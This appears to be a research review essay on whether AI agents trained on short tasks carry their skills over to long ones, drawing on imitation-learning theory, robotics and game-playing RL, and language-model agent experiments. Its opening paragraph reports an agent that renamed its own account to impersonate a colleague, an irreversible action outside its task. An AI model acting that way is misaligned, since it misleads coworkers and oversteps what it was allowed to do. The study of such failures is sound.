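The limit of 6,900 steps depends on the share of irreparable errors staying at 1% however long the task is. That share may well grow, because a longer project gives an agent more occasions to send messages, make payments or delete data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back.

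Errors also become harder to repair as more work comes to depend on them. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to find where the failure began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs from their larger source, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through and surfaced after a further 67% of the run. If the same proportions held for a month-long project, a typical fault would go unnoticed for about three weeks. Restarting from just before the fault would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. These runs overstate the problem because they exclude cases in which agents repaired their errors in time. People had also not yet checked the AI model's judgments.

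Repeated reviews help less when they all tend to miss the same errors. If an agent rebuilding a payroll program has the wrong date for a public holiday, it may use that date in the program, in the tests and in every review. Comparing the program's results with old payslips would reveal the error, but rereading the code probably would not. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable (2026)* argues that agents' blindness to their own errors, together with the difficulty of undoing them, matters more than how often agents err, although its evidence on recovery comes from small samples.

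If the average error rate stays the same, positive correlation between errors at different steps raises the chance of a flawless run, because the errors cluster in fewer runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) instead attributes a faster-than-expected fall in reliability on long tasks to this correlation. That fall is easier to explain if the error rate itself rises with task length. Correlation does harm by making reviews miss the same errors.

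Zhao found such a rise in a controlled test in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger effect. The test used arithmetic rather than agent tasks, but it shows that p can depend on n, which the repair model does not include.

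Extending task length becomes much harder if the share of irreparable errors grows in proportion to it. Suppose the share is 1% in a task of 1,000 steps and 2% in one of 2,000. The 50% length is then about 2,600 steps, compared with 6,900 if the share stayed at 1%, and doubling it requires cutting the agent's error rate to a quarter rather than a half.

The share does not have to grow this way, because agents can save earlier versions, try risky changes on a copy and ask for approval before making a payment. A long project also gives them more chances to notice that something is wrong. How quickly success falls with length also depends on the kind of task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), it fell fastest on a cipher task, where one misapplied edit spoiled everything after it, and more slowly on two other kinds of step-by-step task.

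### Compounding errors in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the model's total error can grow with the square of the task's length. For example, a self-driving car may learn from an expert who always stays in the middle of the lane. Once a small error takes the car towards the edge, the recordings don't cover its position, so it is likely to make another error.

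A learner that errs on one step in 1,000 in the situations an expert would meet makes an average of 0.1 errors in a 100-step task if each error stays isolated. In the worst case, the first error puts it permanently off course and every later step is also wrong, which raises the average to about five. The chance of a flawless run is about 90% either way, so the difference comes entirely from what happens after the first error. In general, the learner makes at most T²ε more errors than the expert on average, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in the expert's situations.

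Learning to recover can reduce this quadratic growth. In DAgger, a method from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), the learner acts and the expert says what to do in each situation the learner reaches. The learner is then retrained with these answers added to its data, and the process repeats. The bound becomes uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small and the bound grows only in proportion to task length. If even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T and the quadratic growth returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case, consulting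 the expert has no advantage over copying recordings of the expert.

DAgger works because the learner practises on its own mistakes, in runs as long as the task. Agents that train by reinforcement learning on short tasks also encounter their own mistakes, but only those that become apparent within a short task. In robotics, *RaC* (2025) trains recovery explicitly, using demonstrations in which a person brings the robot back to a familiar position and then finishes the job. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) concludes that recovery is unlikely to emerge reliably from standard imitation.

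Later theory showed that plain copying can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective of language models, which heavily penalises assigning low probability to the expert's actions. They proved that the number of demonstrations a learner needs doesn't have to grow with task length. This holds if the total reward has a fixed range, the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and the set of behaviours it chooses from doesn't become more complex as tasks get longer. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learners did no worse on longer tasks.

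This is weaker support for cross-length transfer than it may seem, because each demonstration is as long as the task. A hundred recordings might be enough for either an hour-long task or a month-long one, but each recording of the month-long task would be a month long. The theorem gives no reason to think that hour-long recordings would be enough for the month-long task.

Errors also grow with length when the learner can't represent the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that with any training objective that adds up a loss for each token, the gap between such a learner and the best model of its kind can grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. Other methods can avoid this in principle, but the one the paper identifies is impractical to compute. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?*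 (2025) also suggest that the mismatch between learner and expert, rather than a shortage of data, is the deeper cause of compounding errors. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially with task length when a robot copies continuous movements, but at most polynomially when a model chooses among discrete tokens.

If this theory is right, a more capable model could handle longer tasks because it represents the expert's behaviour more accurately, even if it is no better at recovering from mistakes. A longer time horizon is therefore weak evidence that recovery skills learned on short tasks have carried over.

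## Short-to-long learning in game-playing and robotic agents

Agents that walk through mazes, stack blocks or play video games are useful for studying whether skills carry over from short tasks to long ones, because their developers can control the length of every training task. Developers train most of these agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them.

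Some experiments train an agent only on short tasks and then test it on longer ones. Others start with short tasks and lengthen them until the agent is practising the full task. The second kind can show that short tasks help an agent learn long ones, but not that training on short tasks alone would have been enough.

### Training on near goals and testing on far ones

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. A goal-conditioned policy bases this choice on the agent's current state, such as its position, and a goal, so the same policy can take a robot to the door or to the window.

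Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a policy trained on nearby goals will also reach distant ones. Under their strict definition of horizon generalization, a policy that chooses the best actions for every start and goal within some distance of each other is guaranteed to do so for all starts and goals, however far apart. In practice, they look for a weaker result, that training on near goals improves success on far ones.

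Their explanation depends on planning invariance. A policy has this property if the agent acts the same way whether its goal is the final destination or the next waypoint on the best path there:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when its goal is g. On the right, the waypoint w replaces the goal.

For example, an agent might be in a corridor of six rooms, numbered 1 to 6, with a door between each room and the next. The corridor bends back on itself, so rooms 1 and 6 share a wall, with no door in it. The agent has practised every trip of one or two rooms. It is now in room 2 and has to reach room 6. It should go to room 3, but if it judges distance in a straight line, it will go to room 1 and get stuck at the wall.

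A planning-invariant agent avoids this mistake. Room 4 is on the best path to room 6, and the agent has already learned to reach room 4 through room 3. It acts the same way when its goal is room 6, so it goes to room 3 again. Practice on two-room trips has therefore prepared it for four-room trips. Four-room trips prepare it for eight-room trips in the same way, and the proof by Myers and colleagues repeats this doubling until it covers every possible trip.

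### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

The agent still needs a way to tell that room 4 is on the path to room 6. Many goal-reaching agents learn to estimate the distance from each state to each goal, usually measured in time, and choose the action that leaves the least distance to go. A correct distance obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The shortest trip from s to g can't be longer than a trip that stops at w on the way. A quasimetric is a distance that satisfies this rule but can differ between the outward and return trips. This asymmetry matters for a robot that can drop off a ledge in a second but needs a minute to climb back up.

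In the corridor, the agent has recorded that room 4 is two rooms from room 2 and that room 6 is two rooms from room 4, so room 6 is at most four rooms from room 2. An agent can compute all its distances this way. It first sets the distance of every untried trip to infinity, then repeatedly replaces each distance with the shortest sum through any waypoint until nothing changes. Room 6 is then three rooms from room 3 but five from room 1, so the agent goes to room 3.

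Some neural networks are built to satisfy the triangle inequality even before training, but this is not enough, because the inequality only limits how large a distance can be. A network could still put rooms 1 and 6 one step apart, as if the wall had a door, without contradicting any of the one-room and two-room trips. The proof avoids such false shortcuts by using the distance under the best possible behaviour, which a trained network only estimates.

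The proof also assumes that the policy is already optimal for near goals everywhere, so an agent that has practised only in rooms 1 to 4 gets no guarantee about room 6. Planning invariance is not enough without this assumption. A policy that acts at random is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores its goal, but it is bad at reaching near goals and worse at reaching far ones.

### What the experiments found

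Myers and colleagues first used a simple maze and 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each. Only 14% of possible pairs of start and goal had a recorded path between them. An agent that relied on the average recorded travel times did worse as goals got further away. When the researchers corrected those times by looking for routes through waypoints with shorter total times, the agent's success barely fell with distance. This correction is close to a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, so the result is unsurprising, but it shows that short recordings can contain enough information for an agent to make long trips.

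Neural networks did less well. The measure was η, the share of its success that an agent keeps when the goal is twice as far away. In the same maze, η was about 0.8 for CMD-1, which builds the triangle inequality into its network. It was about 0.5 for methods that used straight-line distance between learned representations, and lower for a general-purpose network with no built-in distance function.

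They then trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. The learning algorithm and the type of network both affected how much of the robot's success carried over to the more distant goals, and no method generalized perfectly. They ran two further tests, one with the same robot in a winding maze and one with a simulated humanoid, again training on goals within 10 metres but testing on goals up to 50 metres away. CMD-1 kept more of its success than a standard network did in both tests. The researchers still consider strong horizon generalization in complex settings an open problem.

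*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extended the approach by learning distances across several steps at once as well as one step at a time. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), this improves horizon generalization, including for robots that work from images, but it requires stronger assumptions about the task's structure and can perform worse when those assumptions are wrong.

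These experiments are good evidence that agents can succeed at distances they never practised. Success depends on the method as well as the training tasks. Every agent in the small maze had the same kind of short practice, but some kept far more of their success on longer trips than others did. Transfer worked best when long trips were made up of familiar short ones and the network could use that structure.

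### How far success could extend

Suppose an agent always succeeds at its training distance and keeps the same share η of its success at each doubling. Its chance of success after k doublings is then ηᵏ. The distance at which it falls to 50% is the equivalent of a time horizon:

| Success kept at each doubling (η) | Distance at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the training distance |
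| 0.8 | 8.6 times |
| 0.9 | 96 times |
| 0.95 | about 11,700 times |

Myers and colleagues also add up an agent's success over all distances and find that the total is infinite once η reaches 0.5. The total can be infinite even when the agent rarely reaches distant goals. With η at 0.5, it reaches only 3% of goals 32 times as far away as those it trained on.

The table is more interesting for superexponential growth. Starting at 0.8, the share of success the agent loses at each doubling halves from one row to the next. The first halving multiplies the agent's 50% distance by 11, and the next multiplies it by about 120. If developers could keep halving this loss at regular intervals, the distance would grow faster than any exponential. Better transfer would then have the effect that the strongest version of the claim predicts.

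This result depends on η staying the same at every distance, which Myers and colleagues assume for their arithmetic. Under Ord's constant failure rate, η would fall as distance grows. An agent with 90% success at its training distance would keep 90% of its success rate at the first doubling, 81% at the second and 66% at the third. Halving the failure rate would only double the distance at which the agent succeeds half the time. The robot tests extend to five times the training distance, or a little over two doublings, too short a range to justify extrapolating to hundreds or thousands of times that distance.

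### Making long tasks shorter for the learner

Training on long tasks does not guarantee success on them either. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. The researchers tested them on four simulated robotics tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving two versions of a button-grid puzzle, and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task, they generated up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times as many as usual.

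Park and colleagues tried four standard methods. None could solve all four tasks, and all failed completely with the eight cubes. A model 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, did not solve the problem. The same methods worked on recordings from the same source with fewer objects, so Park and colleagues suspected that the length of the tasks caused the failures.

They tested this on a simulated combination lock, a chain of states in which the agent must choose the correct one of two actions at each state. A wrong choice sends it back to the start. The agent learns how far each state is from the end by adding one step to its estimate for the next state, so an error in one estimate passes into the estimate for the state before it.

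Suppose, for illustration, that every update added an error of 0.1 steps in the same direction. For an agent that updates one step at a time, the estimate at the start of a lock with 4,096 states would be about 410 steps wrong. An agent that updates across 64 steps at a time needs only 64 updates to cover the same chain, so its estimate would be about six steps wrong. Experiments on locks of 256 to 4,096 states showed a similar pattern. The one-step agent got worse faster as the lock grew, and its errors were larger further from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

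On the robotics tasks, updating across several steps often improved results. Splitting the policy into a high-level policy that picks a subgoal and a low-level policy that tries to reach it often helped too. SHARSA, which combines both changes, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, although it did not master all of them.

Park and colleagues did not test short-to-long transfer, since their recordings already covered the kinds of task they tested. But their results suggest why a method may need to split a long task into parts. The low-level policy then only has to reach a subgoal a fixed number of steps away, however long the whole task is. More data and larger models were poor substitutes for splitting the task.

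Updating across 64 steps at a time divides the number of updates by 64, but a chain twice as long still needs twice as many. *Transitive RL* (2025) instead uses the triangle inequality to join two segments of equal length into a longer one. A chain of 4,096 steps then needs 12 rounds of joining, and doubling its length adds one more. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), a similar method did best on all three long tasks when it also carried estimates across at least 25 steps at a time, so joining segments and updating across many steps seem to complement each other.

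*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* instead trains a model to predict states at any chosen distance into the future. The method beat competing methods on a set of 100 robotics and navigation tasks, especially those that required long-range reasoning, though it caps very large distances to keep training stable.

Shortening the problem can also remove information that the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways this can make the best policy impossible to find. In the payroll rebuild, for instance, recordings of single days would give an agent no reason to avoid storing hours in whole minutes.

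### Distant practice can weaken short skills

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training agents on goals at every distance can make them worse at reaching near goals. They gave each agent a perfect planner, which always supplied the best next subgoal at a fixed distance, so the test stayed the same while the distance of the training goals changed.

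Agents that learned by copying recorded actions performed much worse as their training goals became more distant. Agents trained with reinforcement learning declined less, though how much less depended on the method. Distance was not the only factor, since some agents still performed well when training included a few distant goals among many near ones.

Zhou and colleagues think the harm arises because a distant goal gives little information about the next action. Suppose a robot has to move three blocks, and the recordings contain every order equally often. A goal one move ahead shows which block to pick up now, which is worth about 1.58 bits of information. A goal two moves ahead leaves two candidates and is worth 0.58 bits. A goal that shows all three blocks in place gives no information about which to move first. An agent that trains mostly on such goals learns to give less weight to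 all goals, including near ones.

To fix this, the researchers trained a separate policy on near goals only, then made the long-range policy respond to its inputs in a similar way. This improved results across 16 walking and manipulation environments, especially when robots had to handle several objects. Short practice can therefore supply something that long practice doesn't, at least for agents that learn from recordings. But a perfect planner did all the long-range planning in the main tests, so they provide little evidence about whether planning itself carries over.

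### Starting next to the goal

An agent rewarded only for finishing a long task may never finish it by chance, and so may never learn anything. A length curriculum avoids this by starting with short tasks. In robotics, for example, training can start next to the goal and gradually move the starting point farther away.

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues tried this on two mazes and two simulated robot-arm tasks. In one arm task, the robot had to fit a ring onto a tight peg. In the other, it had to insert a key, turn it clockwise, push it forward and turn it back.

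The method needs only one example of a finished state, such as the key already in place. From there, the robot makes 50 random movements, and the states it passes through become new starting points. The researchers keep those from which the robot succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, because it learns little from starts that are too easy or too hard. They then repeat the process from those points, mixing in some earlier starts so that the robot doesn't forget them.

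When the robot instead trained from starting points all over the test area, it succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. Almost all of these successes began with the ring already on the peg or the key very close to its final position. With the reverse curriculum, the robot learned to finish both tasks from a wide range of distant starts.

The method assumes that developers can put the robot in any state, and that random movements can take it from the goal to the starting points and back. These assumptions are reasonable for a key in a simulated lock, but they rule out tasks with major irreversible steps.

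The robot also practised from increasingly distant starting points until these covered the whole test area. Florensa and colleagues therefore showed that short tasks can make long ones learnable, but they did not test whether a robot that stopped training halfway would still succeed from the most distant points. *Backward Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later used a simpler variant that reverses the order of the agent's own recorded steps so that learning starts near the goal.

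### Learning *Montezuma's Revenge* backwards

The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* became a standard test for this kind of problem. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. An agent that acts at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one successful game of about 15 minutes. Their agent first practiced from a point near the end of the recording. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score from that point on, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, repeating this until the agent was playing from the beginning. Other researchers were testing a similar method with a schedule fixed in advance, but Salimans and Chen found that adjusting the schedule to the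 agent's progress was crucial in this game.

They explain the advantage with a simpler problem, in which an agent has to make N correct choices in a row and one wrong choice sends it back to the start. With two options each time, it needs about 2ᴺ random steps to succeed once. If it starts training one choice from the end and gradually moves its starting point back, the total grows only with N². For 20 choices, it needs a few hundred steps instead of roughly a million.

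In this problem, what the agent learns in one position doesn't help it in any other. The curriculum still reduces training enormously, entirely because the agent practises the steps in a good order. A curriculum's success is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned general skills such as planning. The curriculum also doesn't make later doublings of task length easier. Training grows quadratically with length, so a task twice as long takes about four times as much training.

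In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording and 41,098 for the best earlier method. It also used a key that reappears after a while, a feature the researchers hadn't known about. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion game frames.

When Salimans and Chen made the agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to about 10,000. That was still better than earlier published results under such disturbances, but the drop suggests that the agent relied heavily on following one path closely. They could not find settings that worked for the full curriculum on two other games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

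### How far ahead OpenAI Five looked

OpenAI used a different kind of curriculum for OpenAI Five, which learned the team strategy game *Dota 2* by playing against itself. Its developers gradually increased how much the agent valued rewards in the distant future, rather than starting with short games.

The discount factor, γ, controls how far ahead the agent looks. A reward k steps in the future counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. The weights of all future steps add up to 1 / (1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent looks. With γ at 0.998, this is 500 steps, and a reward 500 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. With γ at 0.9997, it is about 3,300 steps.

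OpenAI (2018) reported these two values for the version that had begun to beat amateur teams in June of that year. It described them as half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes, the times after which a reward counts for half. The version that beat the world champions in April 2019 looked further ahead, according to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of their software. Each step lasts about 0.133 seconds of game time, which gives these settings:

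| Agent and stage of training | Discount factor | Steps ahead | Game time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 version, start | 0.998 | 500 | 67 seconds |
| June 2018 version, end | 0.9997 | 3,333 | 7.4 minutes |
| Champion version, start | 0.9978 | 450 | 1 minute |
| Champion version, end | 0.99984 | 6,300 | 14 minutes |
| Rerun, start | 0.9993 | 1,350 | 3 minutes |
| Rerun, end | 0.9996 | 2,700 | 6 minutes |

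A typical game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps. Even with the longest horizon setting, at the start of a game a win at the end counted for only about 4% of its full value. With γ at 0.998, it would have counted for almost nothing.

Berner and colleagues took an agent that had been trained to look three minutes ahead and continued its training with different outlooks. The agent won more often with longer outlooks, up to the longest they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes), although the gains got smaller. What it had learned with a short outlook was evidently a good basis for learning with a longer one.

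The longest setting wasn't essential. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the champion version with a time horizon that never exceeded six minutes. But it had other advantages, because its developers didn't have to keep adapting it to new software.

OpenAI Five learned long-range strategy from short pieces of play. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that the training algorithm traced errors back through only 16 steps of the network's memory at a time, or about two seconds. For later events, the agent relied on its own estimate of future reward. OpenAI had expected such long games to require fundamentally new methods, but concluded that existing methods could handle them at a large enough scale.

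This seems to conflict with the failures that Park and colleagues found. The difference is probably that OpenAI Five kept generating new experience that matched its current skill, while Park and colleagues' agents had to learn from fixed recordings. OpenAI Five also received frequent rewards for collecting gold, defeating opponents and similar achievements, and programmers wrote the rules for some of its decisions, including the order in which to buy items. When OpenAI rewarded a simpler one-on-one agent based only on whether it won, training was about ten times slower and the agent ended up weaker.

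OpenAI Five also practiced extensively on full-length games, playing the equivalent of 180 years of them every day in June 2018. Its history therefore supports the view that agents can learn to act over long periods, and that gradually extending how far ahead they look may help. It doesn't show that an agent can master 45-minute games by playing five-minute ones.

### How office and software work differs

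The theory of horizon generalization provides no guarantees for states that the agent has never seen. A robot that trains on trips of up to 10 metres can visit every part of a maze, so a 50-metre trip takes it only through familiar places. But an agent that trains on ten-minute payroll repairs never encounters the situations that arise in the third week of a rebuild.

Goals are also clearer in these experiments. A position in a maze fully specifies what the robot has to achieve, while "rebuild the payroll program" leaves much of the result unspecified. A planning-invariant agent would start the same way whether it was told to rebuild the whole program or just to write the right first module, but someone has to know which module that is.

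Office work also lacks a reliable measure of how close a task is to completion. One substitute is the share of tests a program passes, but a program can pass most of them and still need a complete redesign. Florensa and colleagues had a similar problem with their robot arm. When they added a reward for moving closer to the final position, the arm got considerably worse at inserting the key, because a straight line towards the goal was often the wrong path.

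Practice in a simulator takes few resources, and developers can restart a game from any moment. With software, they can save a copy of a half-finished program and let an agent continue from there, but restoring the copy doesn't undo steps such as payments. Easily checked software tasks are therefore the real work most similar to these experiments, particularly when an agent can test each part separately and return to an earlier version. Results from mazes and games are a much weaker guide to long projects that depend on other people.

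## Language models trained on short tasks and tested on longer ones

Language models that use tools are closer than robots or game players to the agents METR measures. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether training on short tasks prepares these models for longer ones. The researchers trained a small model on four-step tasks, then tested it on eight- and sixteen-step tasks. It failed most of the eight-step tasks and all of the sixteen-step ones. When the researchers hid most of the data on its display, the same model completed nearly all of them.

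### From four steps to sixteen

Each job is a chain of operations on tables of numbers, such as sorting the rows of one table and then filtering the result. Software tools do the calculations. At every step, the agent sees the tables made so far, the number of calls it has left and two possible next operations, only one of which is right. It picks one and writes the call that runs it. If it picks the wrong one, the software rejects the call, shows an error message and leaves the tables unchanged. The agent can make up to twice as many calls as the job has steps.

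The model was Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which makes it tiny by current standards. It learned by copying correct actions. One version copied 200 four-step jobs, another 100 eight-step jobs and a third 50 sixteen-step jobs, so each saw 800 correct actions. The researchers then tested them on 20 new jobs of each length:

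| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Four-step jobs | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Jobs as long as the test | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The last row combines the three versions, each tested at the length it was trained on. It shows that the model could learn the long jobs, with no more examples of correct actions than it needed for the short ones.

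Compounding errors can't explain why the four-step version failed. In a separate test, the researchers completed every earlier step correctly before asking the model for the next action. On steps after the fourth, the model was right 69% of the time in eight-step jobs and 50% in sixteen-step jobs, which is about chance.

The four-step version also failed at the simplest kind of error recovery. With two calls per step, it could have finished every sixteen-step job even if it always picked the wrong operation first and then tried the other one, but it finished none. Writing the calls was probably not the difficulty, since the 1.7B model wrote 167 of 168 calls correctly when the researchers told it which operation to run.

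### Choosing an action from a fuller display

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, distinguish the number of steps a task needs from the amount of text a model can take in at once, since either can change without the other. In these table jobs, the text to read grows with the number of steps because each step adds a table. The model saw at most three finished results during four-step training, but there are fifteen by the last step of a sixteen-step job.

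To separate these effects, Nie and colleagues used a compact display that shows the contents of only the tables needed for the right next operation and lists the others by name. With this display, the four-step version completed all 20 eight-step jobs and 18 of 20 sixteen-step jobs. The model was the same, so it could already choose the right action late in a long job if the display was simple enough.

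But the compact display also gives the model a hint. The software that selects which tables to show has access to the right answer. If a wrong operation uses a different table, the model can rule it out because that table's contents are hidden.

To check how much this hint mattered, the researchers named the right input table in both displays. The four-step version then completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step jobs with the full display and 19 of 20 with the compact one, so the hint explains part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. When the researchers showed the contents of only the two newest tables, which software can do without knowing the answer, the model completed none of the same 20 jobs. In another set of sixteen-step jobs, this display raised the share of correct choices from 72% to 92%, but only 4 of 20 runs succeeded.

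The amount of text alone doesn't explain the failures either. When the researchers added eight irrelevant tables to eight-step jobs, the average prompt grew from 542 tokens to 2,390, but the number of jobs completed fell only from 8 of 20 to 7.

Changing the display could make a model fail even when it had trained on jobs of the full length. Nie and colleagues trained three 1.7B models on sixteen-step jobs with the compact display. Each completed 50 of 50 new jobs with that display and none of 50 with the full one. Three others, trained with only the two newest tables visible, completed 38 to 44 of 50 with that display and 2 of 50 with the full one. Software that knew the answer never chose the display for these last three, so losing that hint can't explain their failure.

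In a further test, the model had to remove rows with negative numbers if the current table contained any, and sort the table otherwise. Both operations ran without an error, but only one met the goal. The compact display always showed the current table, whichever operation was right. Models trained with this display chose correctly for both jobs in all 50 pairs, but in only 9 pairs when the full display replaced it. Models trained with the full display did little better than chance even with that display, so the test can't show whether their skill would have carried over.

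These results support a limited form of transfer. The skill of choosing the next operation carried over from four steps to sixteen, as long as the display stayed about as simple as in training. In real work, a harness would have to keep the display simple without access to the right answer.

### Larger models and an injected error

A larger model completed more of these jobs, even without training on them. Out of 20 sixteen-step jobs, an 8B model completed none with the full display and 16 with the compact one, while a 27B model completed 16 with the full display and all 20 with the compact one. The 27B model is also from a newer generation, so its size may not be the only reason it did better.

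With the full display, the 27B model made at least one rejected call in every sixteen-step run. It needed 22.8 calls on average but still finished most of the jobs. It must have learned elsewhere how to recover from rejected calls, so some general agentic skills do transfer to unfamiliar work. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned them on short tasks or long ones.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from an injected error. They trained two 8B models on sixteen-step jobs, one with the full display and one with the compact display. In every test run, the researchers made the same wrong call after four correct steps, then left the model 27 calls to finish the remaining 12 steps. The model trained with the full display finished all 50 jobs with each display. The model trained with the compact display finished 49 of 50 with that display but none with the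 full one, where it used up all 27 calls.

Recovering from mistakes in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a general recovery skill. The test also covered only one very mild mistake, a rejected call. This leaves the tables intact, so the model never had to find and repair damaged work.

### A different result in ScienceWorld

The compact display had a different effect in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of school science experiments. Training a 27B model with compact descriptions improved its choice of single actions under both compact and full descriptions. In a small test of complete tasks, models trained with compact descriptions finished 6 of 30 runs when given compact descriptions and 8 of 30 when given full ones. The compact descriptions differed from those in the table jobs, so Nie and colleagues don't treat the table result as a general rule.

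The model still did worse on longer tasks. After training only on tasks of up to 24 actions, it completed 26 of 30 runs on new tasks of that length but 5 of 30 on tasks of 41 to 100 actions. The long tasks also involved different kinds of experiment, so length may not have caused the whole drop.

Training on a mixture of lengths raised the share of correct single actions from 70% to 82%, but completed tasks fell from 46 of 90 to 27. Better single actions therefore don't guarantee more finished tasks. The two kinds of training also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that training on longer tasks does harm.

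### Chains of school mathematics problems

Nie and colleagues trained their models to copy, while other researchers have used reinforcement learning on long problems built from short ones. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school mathematics problems into chains in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem. For example, the first answer might be a babysitter's pay, and the second problem might set the price of a wallet at ten times that amount. The model gets a reward only if the last answer is right. *R-Horizon* (2025) also joins existing problems into long ones, for both testing and training.

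Before training, the 3B model in *h1* solved 83% of single problems. If the errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

Practice on single problems didn't teach these skills. In one comparison, the model's success rate rose from 83% to 87% on single problems but only from 35% to 37% on chains of two, and it didn't improve on chains of four. The researchers then trained a model in stages, on single problems first and then on chains of two, three, four and five. After each stage, it also did better on chains longer than any it had practised. For instance, training on chains of up to three raised its success rate on chains of four from 7% to 16%.

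This is transfer, but it may come mostly from doing the familiar part of the chain better. One way to check is to ask how much of its success the model keeps when a chain grows by one problem. If it solves 40% of three-problem chains and 20% of four-problem chains, it keeps half. The results in *h1* give these figures:

| Longest chain in training | Next length tested | Success before and after training | Share of success kept, before and after |
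|---|---|---|---|
| 2 problems | 3 problems | 20%, 29% | 57%, 51% |
| 3 problems | 4 problems | 7%, 16% | 33%, 41% |
| 4 problems | 5 problems | 4%, 9% | 53%, 51% |

Training changed the share kept only slightly, and in no consistent direction. The model was about as likely to fail the additional problem as before, but it more often solved all the problems leading up to it. This calculation is rough because chains of different lengths contain different problems. Still, it fits the mathematical model in *h1*, which assumes that practice on shorter chains improves basic accuracy but not the skills specific to a longer chain.

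The results in *h1* also roughly show whether later increases in length take less training, since every stage had the same number of training steps and problems. The stages for chains of two, three, four and five problems raised success at those lengths by 17, 9, 3 and less than 1 percentage points. The chain length at which the model succeeds half the time, estimated by straight-line interpolation, rose from about 1.8 problems after the first stage to 2.2 after the second and only 2.4 by the end. If the strongest version of the transfer claim were right, the same amount of training would add more length at later stages, but here it added less. A larger model or more varied problems might have given a different result.

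The final model still did poorly on chain lengths it had never practised, solving 3.5% of chains of six problems and 2.2% of chains of eight, but the original model had solved none. The final model also beat a model trained only on single problems when Motwani and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts at each problem. They take this as evidence that the final model had learned new skills rather than become more consistent at using old ones.

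Some of the improvement extended beyond artificial chains. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after standard training on single problems. The success rate on logic puzzles rose from 23% to 47%, though geometry scores fell slightly. Competition problems require several dependent steps that the solver must identify, so these gains are better evidence of a general skill than success on more chains of the same kind.

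### Learning to combine skills

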